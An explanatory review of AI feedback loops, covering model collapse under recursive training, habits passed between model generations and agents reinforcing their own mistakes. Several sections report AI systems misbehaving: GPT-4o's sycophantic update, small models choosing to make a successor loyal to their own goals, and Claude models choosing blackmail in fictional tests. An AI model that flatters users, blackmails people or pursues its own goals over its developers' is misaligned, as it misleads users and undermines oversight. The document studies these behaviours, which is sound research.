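Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, and the expected variance then stays at σ². But the variance in a typical run still shrinks, to about 36% of σ² after 100 generations. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but equal gains and losses do not cancel. For example, a factor of 1.5 followed by 0.5 leaves 0.75. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance goes to zero with probability 1 even with the unbiased estimate. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that biased estimates speed up collapse, as they do here.

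The mean also drifts, because each model's estimate of the previous mean is off by a random amount. With maximum-likelihood estimates, the variance of the total drift approaches σ². The final model therefore gives nearly every song the same length, typically about one standard deviation from the true mean.

Larger samples slow all of this down. With a million songs per generation, the expected variance takes about 10,000 generations to fall by 1%. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, cite researchers who think variance shrinks too slowly to be a practical concern in most cases.

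### How rare cases disappear

Rare cases can vanish much sooner. Suppose 1 in 1,000 articles is about a certain disease, and each model trains on 1,000 articles written by the previous model. The chance that none of them is about the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each model reproduces exactly the frequencies in its training data, a topic missing from one training set will be missing from every later one.

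A topic that makes up 1% of articles has only about a 0.004% chance of vanishing in the first round. But its share changes at random, and the topic disappears for good if that share ever reaches zero. Shumailov and colleagues prove that such a loop eventually produces articles on only one topic. Each topic's chance of being the one that survives equals its original share, so this topic would have a 1% chance.

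Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases *early model collapse* and the later convergence to a narrow distribution *late model collapse*. They attribute both to three sources of error:

- *Statistical approximation error* comes from training on a finite sample, as in the examples of song lengths and articles.
- *Functional expressivity error* occurs when a model cannot represent the data. A single bell curve fitted to data with two separate peaks puts too much probability in the gap between them. Alone, this error occurs only once, because the next model can copy a single bell curve perfectly.
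- *Functional approximation error* comes from the training method, which may fail to find the best model even with unlimited data.

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, add errors of their own. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) identifies four sources of error in training and sampling them, and shows that truncation (cutting the diffusion process short) is enough by itself to make a model drift away from the real data over successive rounds.

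### The 2024 language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues also tested collapse in OPT-125m, a small Meta language model with 125 million parameters. They first trained it further on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on such text from 115 to 34. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens (words or parts of words).

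They then divided the training text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next generation on the output. They repeated this over several generations and ran each experiment five times.

When later generations of the model received none of the original text, they became worse at predicting real text. Shumailov and colleagues describe the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean an increase of 20 to 28 points or an increase from 20 to 28. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original text, the loss was minor. In one example, the ninth generation continued a prompt about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

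Using beam search to generate text probably made collapse worse in the experiment. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations, so it leaves many unusual ones out of the next model's training data. Repetition was not the only cause, however. When the researchers penalised repeated phrases, perplexity roughly doubled compared with the original experiment.

### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that most earlier experiments discarded old data at each generation, a scheme they call *replace*. On the web, new text is usually added to the old text, so they also tested *accumulate*, in which each model trains on the original data and everything generated since.

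They compare the two schemes mathematically with linear regression. Each model has d inputs and trains on batches of T examples. It generates the labels for the next batch, with fresh random noise of variance σ². Under replace, the expected error of the nth model is

n · σ²d/(T − d − 1)

because each generation adds the same amount of error. Under accumulate, it is

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) · σ²d/(T − d − 1)

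The ith batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it first enters the training set, so its noise moves the model by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

An intermediate scheme trains each model only on the previous model's output, but generates more output each time so that the dataset is as large as in the accumulate scheme. The table gives a later model's error as a multiple of the first model's error.

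| Training data | 10th model | 100th model |
|---|---|---|
| Latest batch only (replace) | 10 | 100 |
| Growing dataset from the latest model only | 2.93 | 5.19 |
| All batches so far (accumulate) | 1.55 | 1.63 |

More synthetic data slows the growth in error, but only accumulate keeps it bounded, because the original data never leaves.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in small language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The table shows the models' loss on test stories, where lower is better. The lower the temperature, the more a model favours the most likely words when it generates text.

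| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulate | Fourth, replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, temperature 1 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters, temperature 1 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

This loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a loss of 1.82 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6, and 5.82 to about 340. Favouring likely words therefore severely degraded the model under replace but had almost no effect under accumulate.

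The slight improvement under accumulate may come from extra training, since a larger dataset meant more training steps. But dataset size does not explain the whole difference between the schemes. When the smallest model trained on an equally large but fully synthetic dataset, its fourth-generation loss was 2.18. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment did not start from human writing.

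Keeping old data did not always prevent degradation. In an experiment with images of faces, the error still rose when model-generated images were added to the old data, though much more slowly than when they replaced it. The generated faces also lost details such as glasses.

### Training on a fixed amount of data

A dataset that grows forever eventually costs too much to train on. Developers could instead keep everything but train each model on a random sample of fixed size. If every generation adds as much data as the original collection, real data make up an eighth of the sample at the eighth generation, and the share keeps falling.

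*Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared this scheme with replace and accumulate in experiments that included estimating Gaussians and fine-tuning language models. Performance got worse slowly with a fixed-size sample, whereas the models collapsed under replace.

The random sample is a poor use of the archive because the original data get no priority over other batches. A developer who knew which data were original could include all of them every time.

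### What counts as collapse

Part of the dispute is about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model has collapsed if its error grows without limit. They found at least three other meanings in the literature: outputs that converge on one or a few types, outputs that become uniform, and the amplification of artefacts from earlier models.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter standard. It counts a model as collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data. Accumulating data can fail badly by this standard. In the regression example, the error stays bounded, but after nine additional batches of data, the tenth model's error is 1.55 times the first model's. With ten batches of real labels, it would have been about a tenth of the first model's, so the synthetic labels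 make the error about 15 times as large.

*Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a theoretical result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it trains on more data. To see how this can happen, suppose 0.1% of a dataset always comes from a faulty source whose average is 1 unit too high. The average of the whole dataset will then be 0.001 units too high however much data one collects, so improvement stops, but only once the error is very small.

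### When most new data are synthetic

In the cases so far, all the real data come at the start. But people keep writing, so a new crawl of the web contains both human and machine text, often unlabelled. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyses this case for a Gaussian. In each round, some of the new samples come from the true distribution and the rest from the current model. The next model trains on all the samples collected so far, which are not labelled as real or generated.

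Let rₜ be the share of batch t that is real, and let wₜ be the batch's share of all the data after it is added. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the model converges to the true distribution if and only if the sum

r₁w₁ + r₂w₂ + r₃w₃ + …

grows without limit. When all batches are the same size, wₜ is roughly 1/t. If 1% of every batch is real, the sum is about 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which has no limit, so the model converges. It also converges if the real share falls towards zero as slowly as 1/ln t. If the share falls as fast as 1/√t, the sum is finite and some error always remains.

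Convergence can be extremely slow, however. If synthetic data make up less than half of each batch, the mean squared error of the estimated mean falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the total number of samples. This is the same rate as with purely real data. If the synthetic share α is above one half, the error falls in proportion to

1/N^(2(1 − α))

Halving the error then takes 32 times as much data when α is 0.9, and about 10¹⁵ times as much when α is 0.99. In one simulated case with α = 0.9, the error rose by 25% before it began to fall. In that case, a dataset of a million samples contains about 100,000 real ones but estimates the mean only about as well as 100 real samples alone.

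This result is compatible with the 0.1% result if their synthetic data come from different kinds of source. In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, the current model generates the data, so the data improve as the model's estimates improve. A fixed faulty model keeps adding the same error.

Experiments with diffusion models agree with parts of the theory. Turgeman and Tirer repeatedly trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. When every round included some new real images, image quality stayed above its starting level, though it eventually stopped improving at high synthetic shares. Without new real images, quality never improved, but the damage stayed bounded. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies a loop that mixes fresh real data with the current model's output in each round, and finds the distribution stable when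 90% of the data are fresh.

More pessimistic results mostly concern a limited number of training rounds or little fresh data. Limited rounds matter because a guarantee about infinitely many models is of little use to a developer who plans to train five more. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that collapse typically appears within a few generations if each has too little fresh real data, and that it is generally considered irreversible. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) calculates that preventing it takes more human data than earlier work implied.

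### Memorised images and discarded variables

The Gaussian analysis measures error in the mean and variance, but a dataset can lose variety while its variance barely changes. For example, if a set of 1,000 different photographs is replaced with ten near-copies of each of 100 of them, the overall spread may be similar even though only about 100 distinct pictures remain.

Shi and colleagues observed a change of this kind in diffusion models. They started with 32,768 CIFAR-10 images and trained each new model only on the previous one's output. Early models generated new images, but later ones mostly copied their training images. The average distance between a generated image and the nearest training image fell almost exponentially over successive generations. When they started with only 1,024 images, even the first model copied its training images.

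The images had gathered into many tight clusters, although together the clusters covered much the same range as before. Shi and colleagues used the distances between nearest neighbours to estimate the training images' *entropy*, a measure of how spread out they were. Entropy correlated strongly (0.91) with the logarithm of the models' originality score, while variance correlated much more weakly. A developer who tracked only variance could miss the change.

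Collapse can also begin before a model is trained. When there are thousands of possible input variables, statisticians often first run a *screening* step that keeps only those most strongly associated with the label. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies this step when each generation's model supplies the labels for the next. Screening then ranks variables by their association with an earlier model's predictions, and can discard variables that matter for the real outcome.

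In the simplest case analysed, the variables are unrelated to each other and each model trains on r examples with p variables, where r is smaller than p. Each generation then multiplies the real signal in the labels by r/p on average. With 50 examples and 100 variables, the signal halves each generation and falls to about 0.1% of its original strength after ten. Eventually the screening step selects variables at random. If three of 1,000 variables matter and the step keeps 100, it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping all three.

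Zhang and Chen tested this on a dataset of 71 samples with activity levels for 4,088 genes. Over successive generations, three screening methods selected genes that overlapped less and less with those they had selected using real labels. Models that used the later selections predicted worse even when trained on real labels, because the discarded genes were no longer available.

Using real labels for half the samples reduced the damage, and so did accumulating data. But when variables are correlated, an irrelevant gene can rank above a relevant one because it is active at the same time as several other relevant genes. If the accumulated labels contain this error, adding more data of the same kind only makes the wrong ranking more certain.

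### Filtering with outside information

Synthetic data can improve a model if someone checks it against a source of information outside the model. Suppose a model answers 1,000 maths problems and gets 600 right. A checker accepts 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. It keeps 570 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so 93% of the new training data is correct, compared with 60% before checking. A checker that accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate would leave the figure at 60%.

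The gain comes from the information the checker provides. A checker can run tests on code or verify each step of a proof. Human choices can have a similar effect, as when Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards for Composer.

Checking can still remove rare or difficult cases. Suppose a model attempts 500 easy problems and 500 hard ones once each, and solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. A perfect checker would keep 450 easy answers and 50 hard ones, so hard problems would fall from 50% of the data to 10%. Developers can correct this by generating more attempts at the hard problems, if the model sometimes solves them.

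No checker can restore a topic that never appears in the model's output. *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) compares ways to use a fixed number of training examples in physics and mathematics. Adding a new real question helped more than adding another answer to an old one. But when the total number of examples was equal, more answers to the original questions worked better than new questions that a model composed from existing ones. The model-composed questions had appeared to help only because they added examples.

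Selecting for variety also helps. From all the real and synthetic images collected, Shi and colleagues repeatedly picked the image least similar to those already chosen. In one experiment with a fixed training budget, this lowered FID, a standard measure of the distance between the generated and real image distributions, from 75.7 to 44.7 at the eighth generation. The method tended to pick real images, although it did not use labels identifying them. On a collection of faces, 65% of the images it selected at that generation were real, compared with 12.5% for random sampling. It did use outside information, however, because a separately trained image-recognition model measured the similarity.

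### The web and deployed models

The best recent estimate, from Visokay and colleagues, is that about 24% of crawlable pages are AI-written or AI-edited. That is below the one-half threshold at which convergence slows in Turgeman and Tirer's model, but the threshold applies to each new batch of data, and the share among newly published pages could be well above 24%. On the other hand, an AI-edited page can contain a great deal of human information, and people have often selected or corrected the AI text they publish.

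Developers can also keep old data when they add a new crawl. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that the training sets for Meta's Llama models grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion over three generations. This growth looks more like accumulating data than replacing it, although the totals do not show how much of the text came from models.

No study appears to have shown that model collapse has harmed a deployed frontier model. Shumailov and Gerstgrasser's language-model experiments used models with at most 126 million parameters, and the worst results came from loops that discarded all the original data. Frontier models have kept improving while AI text has spread across the web, which is evidence against severe collapse. In 2024, Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think* called the fears overstated, "at least for now".

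A new model may be better overall because it is larger or has better training methods, and still know less about rare subjects than it would have with cleaner data. *SynthSentry* (2026), which presents a method for detecting synthetic text in training data, notes that fluency and factual accuracy can diverge in collapsing language models, so fluent writing does not rule out damage. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models on equal amounts of text, one with machine-written pages and one without, and compare their knowledge of rare subjects.

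## How do a model's habits pass into its successors?

A habit can pass from one model to the next even as the models improve. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case, in which several generations of the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures more and more often in their metaphors.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4 the words became even more common, and staff found that most of them were in responses to users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response without that personality.

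The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which explains some of this. OpenAI also checked the rewards used in reinforcement learning by comparing answers to the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as the words became more common in answers with the instructions during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without them.

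OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4's goblin mentions fell. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that this instruction appeared twice in the prompt.

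### The inferred part of the goblin loop

OpenAI explains the spread as a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mention goblins, so the model mentions them more often. Some of its answers then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, and this strengthens the habit.

The evidence for the first half of this loop is good, because OpenAI measured both the difference in reward and the rise during training. It also found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5. But OpenAI inferred that these examples strengthened the habit, and it gives no figure for their effect.

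GPT-5.5's goblins could have come from something other than reused answers. The Nerdy reward may still have been in use when the model's training began. A reward can also spread a habit without any loop, because the same weights produce answers with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI could isolate the effect of the reused answers by training two copies of a model with the same rewards and removing the creature words from one copy's fine-tuning data, but it does not report such a test.

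### Copying with and without selection

A habit grows steadily only if something favours it. With pure copying, a phrase found in 1% of answers would probably disappear by chance eventually, like the rare article topics.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse copying with selection. Their main example is an image generator that offers four versions of each picture. Users pick one to enlarge, and only the chosen pictures enter a dataset that could train later models. Let p(x) be the probability that the current model produces output x, and let r(x) be the reward, a measure of how much users like it. If users choose from a very large number of candidates, with chances proportional to e^r(x), the next model produces x with probability

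p(x) · e^r(x) / E[e^r]

where E[e^r] is the average of e^r over the current model's outputs.

Suppose 1% of answers contain a certain phrase, and the phrase doubles an answer's weight in this choice. The odds that an answer contains it then double each round, from 1:99 to 2:99 to 4:99. The phrase appears in 56% of answers after seven rounds and 91% after ten. Selection is weaker with only four candidates. A user would pick the one answer with the phrase 40% of the time instead of 25%, so a rare phrase would become about 1.6 times as common each round.

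Ferbach and colleagues prove that a loop of copying with selection ends with only the highest-reward outputs that the first model could produce. Such a loop therefore loses variety too, but the reward determines which outputs remain.

Fresh or original data limit the effect. If half of each training set in the example came from the original model and half from selected answers, the phrase would level off at about 7% of answers, which is well below 100% but still seven times the starting level. Selection by people with different tastes can also preserve variety. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) shows that selecting by two different preferences can produce a stable mixture of the outputs each favours.

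*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested copying with and without selection in language models. The researchers gave each model a trait, such as sycophancy, misanthropy or a superstitious belief in luck, and trained a series of successors on its outputs. Another model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth round or later, its score was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

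When successors only imitated earlier outputs, traits mostly persisted or faded. In the experiments with free-form documents, traits grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. In chat experiments, the belief in luck grew when the first model had learned it from 24 examples, but almost vanished by the sixth round when the first model had learned it from 26. In the rare cases where a trait grew, the writing usually got worse too, and one model ended up replying mostly in lucky emojis.

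To add selection, Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The favoured answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, which lacked the trait. Traits could now grow reliably from round to round, sometimes to an extreme. But this growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original model's weights, perhaps because one round of training can change a model only so much. The experiment assumes that users always prefer the newer model's answers, but real users might stop preferring them once a trait became annoying.

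A model's habits can grow stronger without selection. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that social bias grew when language models trained repeatedly on synthetic text, even though no reward favoured bias. On one benchmark, the bias score rose from 0.509 to 1.020 when the same model was updated in every round. Bias increased before general test scores fell, so a developer watching only those scores could miss it.

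### User approval as the selecting signal

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model much more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this reward can favour agreement over accuracy.

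OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The changes also involved memory and newer data, and OpenAI did not measure how much each one contributed. Its account is therefore evidence that user approval can select for sycophancy, but it does not show how strongly.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Before launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its other test results were generally good too, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, so the user trial was unlikely to reveal the model's sycophancy.

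OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on 25 April and began a full rollback on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In principle, ratings of each new model's answers could have been used to train the next model. The rollback stopped this loop after one harmful update, so the episode does not show how far sycophancy would have grown over several.

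### Traits hidden in unrelated data

OpenAI's filter for creature words can stop a habit only if those words carry it. Cloud and colleagues found that traits can also pass through data that seems unrelated to them, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment with several small models.

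Researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal or person, then asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They filtered the output and trained a "student", another copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the sequences. They also trained a control student on numbers from a model with no such instruction, then asked both students about their favourites.

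In the most striking case, a student based on the Qwen model named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. A simple classifier could barely distinguish a teacher's number sequences from ordinary ones, with an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

The effect was weaker in Gemma than in Qwen and almost absent in Ministral. For three animals, Qwen students chose the animal less often after training on numbers from a teacher that preferred it. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, though less strongly than numbers did.

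Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how a student model can acquire a teacher model's preference by training on numbers the teacher produced. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations, the values it computes while processing text, in a roughly constant direction. The shift makes the teacher talk about cats and slightly changes which numbers it produces. A student with the same starting weights can learn to match those numbers by acquiring a similar shift, and it then prefers cats too. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher but kept the instruction, the student acquired almost none of the preference. The student did acquire it when they added the shift without any instruction.

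This explanation also accounts for the effect's main limit, that the teacher and student generally must be the same model. Other models represent cats differently, so the same shift would not help them predict the numbers. This condition could be met when a company trains several updates from one base model, but usually not when text reaches an unrelated model through the web.

The training method also matters. Most of these experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest when the added set was of intermediate size, and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a student named wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it did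 so in 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 13% when there was no system prompt.

Training all the weights may not prevent every kind of transfer. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) reports that students trained this way on a teacher's unrelated decisions did better on a coding test than carefully matched controls. This result may differ because it involves a skill rather than a preference. Students can also acquire a trait that differs from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher's preference for one colour could raise a student's preference for related colours.

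### Text about how AI systems behave

Models also learn from what people write about AI. If much of that text depicts AI systems as deceptive or power-seeking, a model asked to act as an AI assistant might imitate that behavior. Tice, Radmard and colleagues call this *self-fulfilling misalignment* in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They tested it by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI.

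One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, which made up about 1% of the total. In one model's synthetic documents, AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well.

The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

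| Pretraining text | Questions covered by the documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Text about aligned AI had a large effect that extended to new questions, while the extra text about misaligned AI had a small effect that did not. The models were then trained further, as chatbots are, to be helpful and safe, and were prompted to behave that way. The model given aligned examples still chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Even the model given misaligned examples did better than the ordinary one, although adding such examples late in pretraining could cause a lasting increase in misalignment. These were small models answering two-option questions, with one training run per condition,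 so the figures may not predict what larger models do when they act on their own.

The experiment shows that text about AI can change a model's choices. To complete a feedback loop, models' conduct would also have to change what people write about AI, and enough of that writing would have to enter later models' training data. Researchers could test this by comparing web crawls from before and after a widely reported incident, then training otherwise identical models on each.

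One such loop has already formed by accident. Anthropic reports in its 2025 system card for Claude 4 that the pretraining data for Claude Opus 4 included about 150,000 published transcripts from an earlier experiment, in which a Claude model responded to a fictional scenario about its own training. An early version of Opus 4 sometimes treated details of the fiction as real, including instructions to serve the interests of a chicken company called Jones Foods. This happened mostly when a prompt used the transcripts' unusual format or asked about animal welfare. Further training mostly fixed the problem, and Anthropic thinks the transcripts very probably did not affect the model's behaviour more broadly.

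Anthropic now also uses this route on purpose. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) think that some Claude models chose blackmail in fictional tests because their safety training did not cover such situations, so they fell back on expectations about AI from pretraining. Further training on model-written documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Because the constitution, a written standard, guides what these documents depict, they need not repeat the conduct of the model that wrote them. They could still pass on habits that nobody intended, especially if the writer and the student share a base model.

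## What happens when an agent reads what it wrote earlier?

A model's earlier output can also affect it without any training, through its context or the notes an agent saves. A mistake in that text becomes input for later steps, and sometimes for later tasks.

### Mistakes within one task

Mistakes would accumulate over a long task even if they had no effect on each other. A model that gets each step right with probability p gets t steps in a row right with probability pᵗ. With p = 0.99, that probability falls below one half at step 69. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether p stays constant or falls as a model's own mistakes build up.

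The task needs no planning. The context contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake did not make every later turn count as wrong. One possible explanation was that models become less accurate in any long context. Another was *self-conditioning*, a tendency to make more mistakes when the context contains the model's own earlier ones.

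To separate the effect of the history's length from the effect of the errors in it, called self-conditioning, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, any loss of accuracy had to come from its length. In that case, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still nearly perfect at turn 100. But their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, just as it did in smaller models. The researchers suggest that self-conditioning occurs because models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and after many wrong answers another wrong answer is a likely continuation.

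Such a loop could settle, as the jazz feed did. If a model made mistakes on 1% of turns with a clean history, and each percentage point of errors in the history added half a point to that rate, its error rate would level off at 2%. The experiment set the error rate in the history by hand, so it measured how old mistakes affected new ones but not what error rate the full loop would reach.

Models that reason before they answer avoided the problem. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to get the task right rather than to continue the text. The models also reasoned afresh on each turn, without their earlier reasoning in the context, and did not refer back to their old answers.

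Ordinary models prompted to reason step by step still lost accuracy as errors in the history increased. Telling them to check their answers helped only partly. Removing old turns from the context reduced self-conditioning, but many agents need their earlier results. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in agents on more realistic benchmarks, such as household tasks in a text-based world and online shopping.

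A mistake can also persist without causing any new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model wrote a running count, added two numbers and copied out some codes. Without interference, it never miscounted in 8,000 steps. In a follow-up experiment, Serval raised the count in the model's latest answer by 10 at about step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still 10 too high 20 steps later. Sinha and colleagues' scoring rule would register no new mistakes, because each count was one more than the last, even though every line was wrong.

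When Serval put a reminder of the true count before each message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. The reminder came from a program that had the right answer, so the model did not find the mistake by itself.

The count was also easy to disturb. Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, and the model then miscounted in all 20 runs. On one of the two computers, about 63% of all lines had a wrong count. The error rate for the sums did not rise. The model worked out each sum from the current record but had to take the count from its own previous line, so one wrong count could make all the later ones wrong.

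### Finding its own words on the web

A chatbot that searches the web can find its own earlier outputs after people have published them. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on the social network X, and the phrase became a meme. xAI released a new version, Grok 4, within days. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and found the meme. xAI explained this publicly and changed the model's instructions.

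This loop went from one version's posts, through the people who shared them, to the next version's search results. It took about a week and required no training on the posts. The Claude transcripts about a fictional chicken company came back through training data, which is much slower. That route is also harder to block, because an instruction can stop a model from searching for its own name but cannot remove what the model has already learned.

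### From one task to the next

An agent with memory typically writes a record after each task. When a new task arrives, the system puts the records of similar tasks in the model's context, and the agent's actions on that task become another record.

A chatbot's wrong answer can return through its memory or through the user, who may believe it and ask a follow-up question that assumes it is true. *When Errors Become Memories* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes in 144 constructed conversations. Each conversation had four versions, with the error in the chatbot's memory, the next question, both or neither. The error's influence usually faded over later turns, but lasted longer when the error was in memory. Sometimes the error disappeared from the chatbot's ordinary replies and came back when the chatbot was asked about it directly. Correcting the questions alone removed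 27.5% of the remaining error, correcting the memory alone removed 70.2%, and correcting both removed 98.3%.

Some agents keep a single summary and rewrite it after every step. Each new summary draws on the old one, so a false claim can pass from one version to the next. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes one run in which false claims stayed in the summary even after the agent had observed evidence against them. One run cannot show how common this is. Choi and colleagues also point out that a memory can lose errors simply by forgetting, and that it may lose correct facts the same way.

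When an agent stores separate records, what it stores strongly affects how well it performs. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* with three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about hospital records by writing code, one planned the path of a car, and one identified attacks on a computer network. Each started with 100 or 180 records and worked through 1,200 to about 2,400 tasks. The table shows how often each agent succeeded.

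| What the agent added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that an AI judge approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that closely matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

An agent that stored all its results did worse than one that stored nothing new, while one that stored only good results did better. Xiong and colleagues attribute both findings to *experience-following*: the more a new task resembles a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembles the old output. As the memory grows, it contains more close matches, so the agent copies more of its old outputs, including the mistakes.

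To test how the driving agent's mistakes affected it, they gave it the same retrieved examples but replaced its own paths with the correct ones. This version did better from the start. Its lead kept growing when the agent stored everything or relied on the AI judge. When the agent stored only good results, the lead shrank, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent's own paths worked slightly better as examples than the correct ones.

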